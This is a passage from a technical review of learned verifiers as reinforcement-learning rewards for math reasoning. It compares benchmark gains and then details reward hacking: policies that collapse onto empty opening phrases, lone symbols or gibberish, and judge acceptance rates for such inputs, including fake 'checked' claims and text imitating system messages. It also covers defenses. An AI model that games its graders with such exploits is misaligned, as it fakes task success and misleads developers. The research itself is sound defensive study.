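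Runs with two other trained verifiers showed no sign of reward hacking. One used General-Verifier with the same kind of prompt, and the other used xVerify-3B, which outputs its verdict without reasoning. Between steps 50 and 550 of the xVerify-3B run, the training reward rose from 0.433 to 0.556, the oracle reward was never more than 0.004 below it, and the policy's AIME score rose from 6.9% to 21.7%. Huang and colleagues therefore used three trained verifiers as rewards, and the policy hacked one of them, in a single run.

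### Grading the final test differently

A rule-based grader can also distort the comparison after training, because it will mark correct answers wrong if a policy trained with a learned verifier writes them in unusual forms. Huang and colleagues therefore regraded the benchmark answers with GPT-4o in the earlier version of their paper.

Scores on Minerva Math changed the most after regrading. The score of the policy before training rose from 25.7% to 39.0%, so the rules had missed about a third of its correct answers. The policy trained with rules rose from 37.5% to 53.3%, and the one trained with the untrained verifier rose from 41.2% to 50.0%. Regrading therefore put the policy trained with rules ahead, although Huang and colleagues had worried that rule-based tests would be unfair to the hybrid.

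Across all six benchmarks, the hybrid averages 60.4 and rules average 58.4 when GPT-4o grades the answers. These averages use single-attempt AMC scores. Replacing those with the 32-attempt scores, which should be safe because AMC answers are easy to grade, changes the averages to 59.4 and 58.4. The learned verifier's lead over rules in the best-known comparison is therefore about one point. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so this figure is not definitive, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the grader.

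### A verifier that answers in one word

Xu and colleagues built a hybrid that uses less compute around TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that outputs only "True" or "False". They fine-tuned TinyV on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training with TinyV took 6% longer than training with rules. They also tried a version that reasons before giving its verdict, but it was too slow for regular use.

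The hybrid helps mostly with problems where the rules accept no rollout. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems. When two larger language models regraded the same rollouts, that figure fell to 35%. The other 15 percentage points are problems that had correct rollouts but gave the policy no learning signal because the rules rejected them.

Xu and colleagues trained two policies on 5,000 hard problems that had produced false negatives before. These are the final scores:

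| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, hybrid | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC 2023 and 2024 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

The average gains, 2.6 and 2.8 points, look similar to Huang and colleagues' result. But for Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of about 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because rules have trouble checking the answers. Without that set, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 1.6 depends mostly on solving four more AMC problems.

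A language model graded HardVerify-Math, while the rule-based checker from training graded the other three sets. The 10-point gain could mean that the policy solves more problems of this kind, because its correct answers to similar training problems now earned rewards. It could also mean that the policy learned to present answers in a way that language models accept. Half of the benchmark comes from the same dataset as the training problems, although no benchmark problem was used in training. Both effects probably contribute, but the scores don't show how much each one does.

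The choice of problems mattered about as much as the verifier. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with rules on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems averaged 49.2, 2.6 points below the one trained with rules on the harder set. It did especially badly on HardVerify-Math, at 53.0%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference between the two problem sets was only half a point.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false positive rate. That rate determines the hybrid's false positive rate, so the hybrid's J is unknown. Training with TinyV produced better policies than training with rules alone, which suggests that the policies did not exploit TinyV badly, but Xu and colleagues did not track an oracle reward throughout training with TinyV.

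Other comparisons also show modest gains. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, although xVerify is far more accurate on fixed tests. They also describe a method from Cai and colleagues that uses a learned verifier to regrade about 10% of the answers that the rules reject. The method estimates the rule-based checker's false negative rate from that sample and corrects the policy's updates for it. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. When the researchers planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, it scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the correction.

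### Judges too weak to train with

Learned verifiers can also make a policy worse without a dramatic collapse. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 103,000 math problems, in separate runs that used either Math-Verify or one of four language models as the verifier. On their own balanced test of answer checking, the two weakest language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, scored 61% and 81%, and Qwen3-4B scored 92%. They found that training with Qwen3-4B or GPT-OSS-20B, a larger OpenAI model, produced clear gains on math benchmarks, and that weaker verifiers could lower the policy's accuracy.

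Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a threshold in judge accuracy. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or below made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges at 92% or above improved it. These two numbers are the scores of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and the experiment included no judge between them, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range. It may also differ for other policies, because an instruction-tuned model starts with more skill to lose than a base model.

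In theory, random errors would not cause such losses. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy, minus one, so Qwen3-1.7B had a J of about 0.62 and Llama-3.2-3B about 0.22. Both are positive, so random errors at these rates would have slowed learning without reversing it. Either the judges' errors followed patterns that the policy could learn, or the judges did much worse on the policy's responses than on the test. Yan and colleagues attribute the losses to bias in the rewards, but they say their study could not identify reward hacking.

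A weak verifier can also limit training on programming tasks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving at a reward of 0.704, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871.

Accuracy thresholds do not carry over to rule-based checkers. Math-Verify scored only 67% on Yan and colleagues' test, but it fails mostly by rejecting correct answers, which usually harms a policy less than accepting wrong ones.

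### Answers that rules cannot check

The choice of verifier should matter most when the reference answers are complicated. According to the formula for the hybrid, a learned verifier can raise J by at most the share of correct answers that the rules reject, and that share is small for short, simple answers. The gains on DeepScaleR therefore come from problems where a learned verifier can add little.

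*Reasoning over mathematical objects* studies the opposite case. The researchers, most of them at Meta, generated 248,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found Math-Verify surprisingly fragile on such answers and concluded that a strong language-model verifier is crucial for training on them. Of the training setups they compared, the one that used GPT-OSS-120B gave the best results.

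They trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on these problems. On a benchmark of 2,558 problems with the same kinds of answers, the models improved by 7% to 18% on average over their starting points. The models also improved on simpler answer formats, by 7.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, and by 12% to 25% on a multiple-choice science test. Using a learned verifier to train a policy on problems that rules cannot grade can therefore improve its score on problems that rules can grade.

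These gains do not show how much the verifier helped, because the starting models had not trained on the new problems with any verifier. The trained models also beat other models built from the same starting points, but those had trained on different data. OpenAI's o3 graded the final test, and it may share some of the training verifier's mistakes because OpenAI made both. Still, o3 was usually right when it and Math-Verify disagreed, so rule-based grading would have been much less accurate.

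Turning problems with complicated answers into multiple-choice questions would let a program check them exactly, without a learned verifier, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives evidence against this. When the researchers removed the options from a set of such questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69.3% to 55.6%, and o3's from 69.1% to 62.9%. Some of the drop is inevitable, since writing an answer is harder than choosing one. But in one problem they examined, Qwen3-235B used the options to work backward to the right choice, then made false assumptions when it had to derive the answer itself. Their best training setup also left out multiple-choice problems.

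### Gains from random rewards

A model's benchmark scores can improve after training even if the verifier supplies no useful information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with rewards that were random and did not depend on whether its answers were correct. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards.

A random reward has a J of zero, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no steady progress. Researchers disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves anyway. One explanation is that GRPO's cap on update size favors responses the model already tends to write, including a style of reasoning through code that happens to work well. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on an uncontaminated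 benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the cap's effect is too small to explain the gains and that strong models improve under random rewards whether or not they are Qwen models. The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo2, and they mostly vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

For this model and benchmark, a perfect verifier improved the score by only 7.7 points more than a random one did. Any difference between two reasonable verifiers has to fall within that range, so the 1-point gain that Xu and colleagues measured for the same model on MATH-500 matters more than it looks. Contamination affects both policies in a paired comparison, but it probably makes the worse verifier look better, since even a poor reward can bring out answers the model has memorized. An uncontaminated benchmark might therefore show a larger advantage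 for accurate verifiers, or a larger loss from exploitable ones.

It is not yet known how far these results extend beyond Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central findings rest on a single random seed. Huang and colleagues' table has one run per verifier, and Xu and colleagues' has one for each combination of policy, data and verifier. Gaps of 2 or 3 points between single runs could easily change on a rerun, especially when AMC contributes a quarter of the average and each AMC problem is worth more than a point. The collapse near step 450 is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but it is unknown how often it would happen again.

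## How policies learn to exploit learned verifiers

The collapse near step 450 of Huang and colleagues' run happened because of how GRPO treats rare successes. If the verifier accepts only one response in a group, GRPO gives that response a large advantage, even if it is worthless, and the policy produces similar text more often. That text can spread until it replaces attempts to solve the problem.

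### From one accepted output to all of them

Suppose a policy trains on hard problems with 16 rollouts each, and one rollout contains only a phrase that introduces a solution, with no solution after it. The verifier accepts the phrase every time, and all the real attempts in the group are wrong. As the phrase becomes more common, the advantages change:

| Rollouts with only the phrase | Advantage of each | Advantage of each failed attempt |
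|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none left |

Training pushes the policy toward the phrase most strongly when the phrase is rare. Once the phrase is common, training pushes just as strongly against a failed attempt, so the policy learns to stop attempting the problem. When all 16 rollouts contain only the phrase, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not push the policy back.

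A phrase that fools the verifier on every problem can spread faster than a real skill. Updates from the whole batch reinforce the same few tokens, while a correct solution to one problem helps much less with the next. The phrase is also easier to repeat, because the policy has to get only a handful of tokens right, compared with hundreds for a solution.

A phrase that fools the verifier increases the policy's reward if the verifier accepts it more often than the policy solves the problem. A phrase that works half the time would help a policy that solves 30% of its problems, but not one that solves 80%. Weak policies on hard problems therefore gain the most from an exploit.

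### A policy that wrote only opening phrases

The clearest case is in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, where Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 general questions, not only math. Qwen2.5-72B judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer, without a rule-based checker. They trained with REINFORCE, using four responses per question and normalized rewards.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence surged, meaning its token probabilities moved far from those of the starting model. The run penalized this drift, but too weakly to prevent the collapse.

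Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases, the entire response was the same two-word heading announcing a thought process. Twelve similar phrases made up another 5%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, so a policy that tried to answer the questions would have needed to get about 90% of them right to receive the same reward.

From the reward curve alone, this run would have looked like a success. The fall in response length was a warning sign that anyone could have seen without a more trusted judge, but an exploit that produces responses of normal length would not show up this way.

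### A lone symbol and a string of gibberish

Huang and colleagues gave their verifier only the final answer, which a program extracted from the response, so their policy exploited it in other ways, with the lone symbols and gibberish already mentioned.

Huang and colleagues show the verifier's reasoning in an example of each kind. In the first, the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered with an opening brace. The verifier described this answer as a set containing 0.3, which could only have come from the reference answer, then argued that a one-element set is equivalent to its element. In the second, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy answered with gibberish. The verifier copied out the gibberish and, without comparing it to the reference, concluded that the two were equivalent.

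The first mistake is closely related to what makes learned verifiers useful. To match "one half" to 1/2, a verifier has to judge an answer by its likely meaning rather than its form. When the answer was a lone brace, the verifier inferred a meaning that wasn't there.

### Judges that accept an empty response

Zhao and colleagues tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They used ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six words or phrases that introduce a solution, in four languages. Each judge graded these responses on about 18,000 questions from five test sets. The prompt for the general models included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

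The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted, averaged over the ten inputs. The last column shows the highest rate for a single input on a single test set.

| Judge | All five sets | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
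| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

The last column matters most for training because a policy needs only one input that fools the verifier. On AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted six of the ten inputs at most 0.1% of the time, but it accepted one of the opening phrases 87% of the time.

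The exact wording matters less than the kind of phrase. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the three English ones, and GPT-4o also accepted many of these. On GSM8K, it accepted the new phrases 26.3% of the time on average, and one of them 50% of the time. A policy could therefore come across an exploit in many ways.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Joshi, whose search covered studies up to September 2026, still quote the same rates, so there is little evidence about the strongest current models. They also describe a more aggressive test that used a judge's own output probabilities to find tokens likely to flip its verdict. These tokens pushed false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but this is an upper limit. With more realistic tokens added to a response, the rates were 27.5% to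 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based ones.

### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues compared seven Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's barely more than chance. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

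They attribute the last rise to large judges' tendency to solve the problem themselves. Such a judge then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response, and accepts the response if the two agree. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge with nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

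If judges accept empty responses because they solve the problems themselves, they should accept more of them on problems they can solve. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fit this prediction, with their highest acceptance rates on grade-school problems and their lowest on AIME. Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite pattern, although it is the model that Zhao and colleagues saw solving problems on its own. Llama-3-70B's rate is also slightly higher on the harder sets. Self-solving is probably part of the cause for some judges, but it can't explain all of these results.

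Asking a judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 22.1% to 51.6% on MATH. Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

### Which verifiers resist

Huang and colleagues tested their verifiers with a wider range of bad answers. They took 471 training problems and paired each with 13 kinds of answer that should never earn a reward. These included lone symbols, random strings, statements that the answer is correct, and text that imitates instructions to the verifier. The table shows how often some of the verifiers accepted them:

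| Verifier | Average of 13 kinds | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Claims of having checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, prompted | 23.7% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' own, 1.5B | 18.8% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 12.3% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 3.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
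| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Huang and colleagues found that every generative verifier they tested accepted some kinds of bad answer fairly often, while xVerify, the discriminative one, accepted almost none. They suggest that generative verifiers are more vulnerable because an attack can disrupt their written reasoning. For example, a false claim that someone has checked the answer can become a step in that reasoning.

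The output format can't fully explain xVerify's resistance, though. The general models in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave only a YES or NO, and Llama-3-70B still accepted 80.6% of the empty responses. A 7-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses, which also outputs only a verdict, accepted 1.1%. Both xVerify and this model were trained to give a verdict directly, which seems a more likely source of their resistance than the format alone. xVerify's resistance may also come partly from the strictness it showed in Li and colleagues' test.

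### Reward models that score each step

Process reward models have no reference answer to limit what they accept, so a policy has more ways to raise its score without solving the problem. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems in separate runs with different rewards. One run used a rule-based checker. Another used a process reward model with 7 billion parameters and multiplied its step scores to get a single reward for the response:

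$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_S$$

Here r_j is the score of step j, between 0 and 1, and S is the number of steps. The policy trained with the rule-based checker scored 71.11% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH-500, while the one trained with the process reward model scored 31.16% and 14.2%. The GSM8K entry in Gupta and Joshi's summary table, 71.11 → 31.16, compares the final scores of these two policies and does not show a decline within one run.

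The policy had learned to write responses that looked like good solutions. Agrawal and colleagues compared wrong answers that the reward model scored highly with wrong answers that it scored poorly. The highly scored ones were longer, had more steps, and overused certain stylistic and structural words. The reward is the product of the step scores, so extra steps can't raise it, but they barely lower it if they score close to 1. Ten steps scored at 0.9 give a reward of 0.35, while ten steps scored at 0.99 give 0.90. The policy probably found a style of step that scored close to 1 regardless of the mathematics.

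The exploiting policy's responses scored an average of 0.51 under the process reward model used to train it and 0.03 under a second one not used in training. Only 1.7% of its final answers were correct, mainly because the comparison used problems chosen for being hard. Policies trained in other ways did no better on them.

The damage depended heavily on the setup. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the run with the process reward model scored 92.00% on GSM8K, nearly the same as the 92.33% with rules. That run trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could drift. The reward model even helped the small policy when Agrawal and colleagues trained that policy only on MATH problems it had never solved. It scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with the reward model, compared with 20.0% with rules. When every attempt fails, a rule-based checker provides no signal, so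 even a flawed reward model can help.

Part of a process reward model's score depends on wording. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from *Reward Under Attack* (2026) in which a policy was trained with GRPO against such a model, and 43% of its gain in reward vanished when its responses were rephrased. Rephrasing should not change the mathematics, so a score based on the mathematics would have barely changed. The remaining 57% may not all be real improvement, because some exploits, such as adding plausible but useless steps, would still work after rephrasing.

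### Why a better test score can hide an easier exploit

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, is accurate on ordinary answers. It scored 94.3% on Yan and colleagues' balanced test, compared with 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. But it accepted about five times as many empty responses as the smaller model.

A fixed test can miss this because a false positive rate is an average over the kinds of wrong answer in the test:

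$$\rho^+ = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here w_k is the share of wrong answers that are of kind k, and f_k is the rate at which the verifier accepts that kind. Suppose that 99.9% of a test's wrong answers are ordinary mistakes and 0.1% are empty phrases. Verifier A accepts 5% of the mistakes and none of the phrases, so its ρ⁺ is 5.0%. Verifier B accepts 1% of the mistakes and 90% of the phrases, so its ρ⁺ is 1.1%. B looks much better on the test, but training changes the shares w_k. If the policy starts writing such phrases in 94% of its wrong responses, B's ρ⁺ rises to about 85% although B hasn't changed.

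*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift more generally. Early in training, a high reward usually indicates a good answer. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features influence the score more.

Fine-tuning a verifier on ordinary answers can widen this gap. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on roughly 20,000 pieces of reasoning about a strong model's responses to 1,000 problems. Those responses were serious attempts, so the verifier had few chances to learn that a lone symbol is wrong. After fine-tuning, it recognized more correct answers, but its average acceptance rate for the 13 kinds of bad answer also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%. For text imitating a system message, the rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%.

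Testing against known attacks doesn't show that a policy will be unable to exploit a verifier during training either. Fine-tuning halved the verifier's acceptance of gibberish, but gibberish was still one of the two exploits the policy later used. Gupta and Joshi also mention a process reward model that withstood attacks based on its own gradients, which show which changes to the text would raise the score most, but a policy still learned to exploit it during training.

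A verifier can also miss more wrong answers as the policy improves, even when the policy doesn't appear to be exploiting it deliberately. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, probably because better models make more convincing mistakes. A reference answer should reduce this effect, but nobody has yet measured how much of it remains during training.

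### Runs that showed no hacking

Many policies train on learned verifiers without collapsing. Huang and colleagues' policies did so with the untrained model, General-Verifier and xVerify-3B, although the first two had clear weaknesses. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the untrained one accepted lone symbols almost as often, and General-Verifier accepted more gibberish. A weakness therefore does no harm until the policy happens to produce outputs that exploit it often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

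That was less likely in those runs because a rule-based checker ran first and accepted most correct answers, so the policy could earn plenty of reward by solving problems. The learned verifier also received only the extracted answer, so an opening phrase alone would have been useless, even if the verifier were as susceptible to one as General-Verifier.

Whether a policy collapses also depends partly on chance. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, ten runs on MATH used a judge that outputs only a verdict and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and the exploit had taken over within about 170 steps. If half of all runs with a given verifier collapse, a single run has an even chance of making that verifier look safe, and Huang and colleagues ran each verifier only once. The collapse they observed also came late enough that a 400-step run would have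 missed it.

Yan and colleagues and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* report gains from training with stronger judges, and these gains are better evidence that exploitation is avoidable. They rule out a collapse, but a policy can improve at math and still earn part of its reward from the verifier's mistakes.

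## Making learned verifiers harder to exploit

To stop policies from exploiting learned verifiers, researchers have retrained the verifiers, changed their inputs, used rules to limit how much reward a learned model controls, adjusted updates for known error rates, and periodically used a trusted judge. Most of these methods work against the exploits their designers had in mind, but few have been tested against a policy that could search for new ones.

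### Training the verifier on worthless answers

Zhao and colleagues built learned verifiers that they call Master Reward Models. They started from an existing set of 160,000 responses, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labeled it wrong. A typical example states only that the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. None of these sentences matched any of the ten empty responses used for testing.

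The table shows how often four verifiers accepted the ten empty responses:

| Verifier | Average, five test sets | Average, NaturalReasoning | Highest rate for one input on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 responses | 1.1% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |

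Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded responses. On the three math sets, the verifier trained without truncated answers already accepted at most 0.1% of the empty responses, so adding truncated answers to the training data could barely lower that rate. The added examples helped mainly on general questions.

The truncated answers did not make the verifier noticeably stricter with real answers. On Yan and colleagues' balanced test, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 94.5% with them and 95.0% without them. On the hard split, it scored 84.4% with them and 82.5% without them. The fix requires 20,000 short completions and a slightly longer fine-tuning run, and adds no compute per verdict.

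It covers only one family of exploits, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that cues near the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might fool a verifier too. They also tested the new verifiers only on fixed inputs and never trained a policy with them.

Gupta and Joshi tested a similar repair by training policies against the repaired judge. They took the judge whose exploit had caused five of ten runs on MATH to collapse, fine-tuned it on the tokens they had found to flip its verdicts, and repeated the training. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. None of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets happened again. But a fresh search found new tokens that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. On hard problems, that may be often enough for a policy to gain from exploiting them, so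 a developer might have to repeat the search and the fine-tuning.

### Changing what the verifier reads

Leaving the question out of the prompt takes no extra compute, and it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses on MATH to 2.8%. On AIME problems, the rate fell from 54.0% to zero. The change helped the smaller Qwen2.5-7B less. Its average acceptance rate on MATH fell from 22.1% to 6.1%, but it still accepted the single word "Solution" for 22.2% of the problems.

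Without the question, though, a verifier can't settle cases like the earlier angle and unit examples, which are among the reasons developers want a learned verifier. Zhao and colleagues recommend dropping the question for math and keeping it for general reasoning, but they measured only how the shorter prompt affects empty responses, so we don't know how much it hurts grading of real answers.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts is much more expensive, and the examples given earlier showed that it can backfire. The table gives the acceptance rate for empty responses before and after this change:

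| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

After the change, all four judges accept empty responses most often on grade-school problems and least often on AIME. This fits the earlier explanation that judges solve the problem themselves, since reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so.

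Voting can't remove a mistake that all five samples share. Using different models may not help much either. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Letting rules limit the learned model

In a hybrid verifier, the learned model can give full reward to any answer that the rules reject, so an answer that exploits this model gets the same reward as a correct one. Two other designs give the learned model less influence over the reward.

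Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use the rules as a gate and a reward model to rank rollouts on either side of it. Their method is called HERO. The reward model scores every rollout without a reference answer, and HERO converts the scores like this:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject the rollout} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept it} \end{cases}$$

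Here u is the rollout's rank by reward model score, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), among the rollouts in its group that got the same verdict from the rules. The settings α and β control how much the reward model's score affects the reward. With both at 0.1, rejected rollouts get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so a rejected rollout always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores.

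The reward model needs such a limit. Tao and colleagues tested it on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, using several score thresholds for accepting an answer. The loosest threshold accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these two rates, never exceeded 0.51 at any threshold. The better of two Math-Verify setups had a J of 0.68, and the other had a J of only 0.37.

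The gate also limits how far HERO can repair false negatives. Suppose a group of eight answers includes two correct ones, and the rules reject one of those. If α and β are 0.1 and the reward model ranks the rejected correct answer first among the seven rejected ones, with evenly spaced scores, its advantage is −0.04. It would be −0.38 under rules alone and +1.73 under a hybrid that accepts it. HERO almost stops punishing the answer but doesn't reinforce it. The same limit applies to a worthless answer that fools the reward model.

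The ceiling no longer applies when the rules reject every rollout in a group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the scores so that the top-ranked of eight evenly spaced rollouts gets an advantage of +1.53 however small α is. HERO also doubles or halves a problem's rewards according to how much the reward model's scores vary, and the division cancels this too. Both α and this weighting therefore work as intended only with a version of GRPO that skips the division.

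Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 2,000 problems. On test problems whose answers are hard to check, the policy scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. A language model graded those answers, so part of the gain may come from how the policy presents its answers. Simply adding the two rewards made training unstable.

VeriGate, from Agrawal and colleagues, gives the learned model no say at all unless every rollout in the group fails the rule-based check. In that case, GRPO would learn nothing, and a process reward model scores the steps instead. Each step gets credit for itself and everything after it:

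$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in rollout i, and S_i is the number of steps. VeriGate subtracts the group's average from each sum, divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the step. A trick that raises all of a group's sums by the same amount therefore doesn't change the advantages.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also led to less reward hacking than training on the process reward model's combined score, which severely degraded the smaller policy.

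The amount of protection the gate gives depends on the problems. With the smaller policy, every rollout failed on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, every rollout failed on 82.9% of problems before training and 78.2% after. The process reward model would therefore control most of the groups on DAPO-MATH, where Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness less well than on MATH-500.

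The sums could also reward padding a solution with plausible steps, which was impossible when the reward was a product of step scores. Suppose that one failed rollout has four steps and another has eight, and that every step scores 0.9. The first step of the short rollout gets an advantage of +0.08, and the first step of the long one gets +1.90. The lower rate of hacking suggests that the policies didn't exploit this weakness much, at least within those runs.

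### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and someone has measured its error rates, a formula can cancel their average effect. The average reward is ρ⁺ + Jt, where t is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by J gives a surrogate reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{J}, \qquad E[\hat{r} \mid t] = \frac{\rho^+ + Jt - \rho^+}{J} = t$$

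The surrogate is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true reward. For the language-model verifier with a ρ⁺ of 33.6% and a J of about 0.50, an accepted rollout gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. This verifier accepts 83.8% of correct rollouts, so a correct rollout averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1, while a wrong one averages 0. The individual verdicts are no more accurate than before, so a correct rollout that the verifier rejects still gets −0.67.

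Standard GRPO undoes the correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this either by dropping the division or by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation without errors, which they get by subtracting the variance that the errors add.

Without the division, the corrected advantage is the ordinary one multiplied by 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same error rates for every problem, so the correction multiplies every reward-driven update by the same constant. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in learning rate. Scaling the updates up can still help because it strengthens the effect of the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from an earlier model. It also magnifies chance variation, by a factor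 of ten if J is 0.1.

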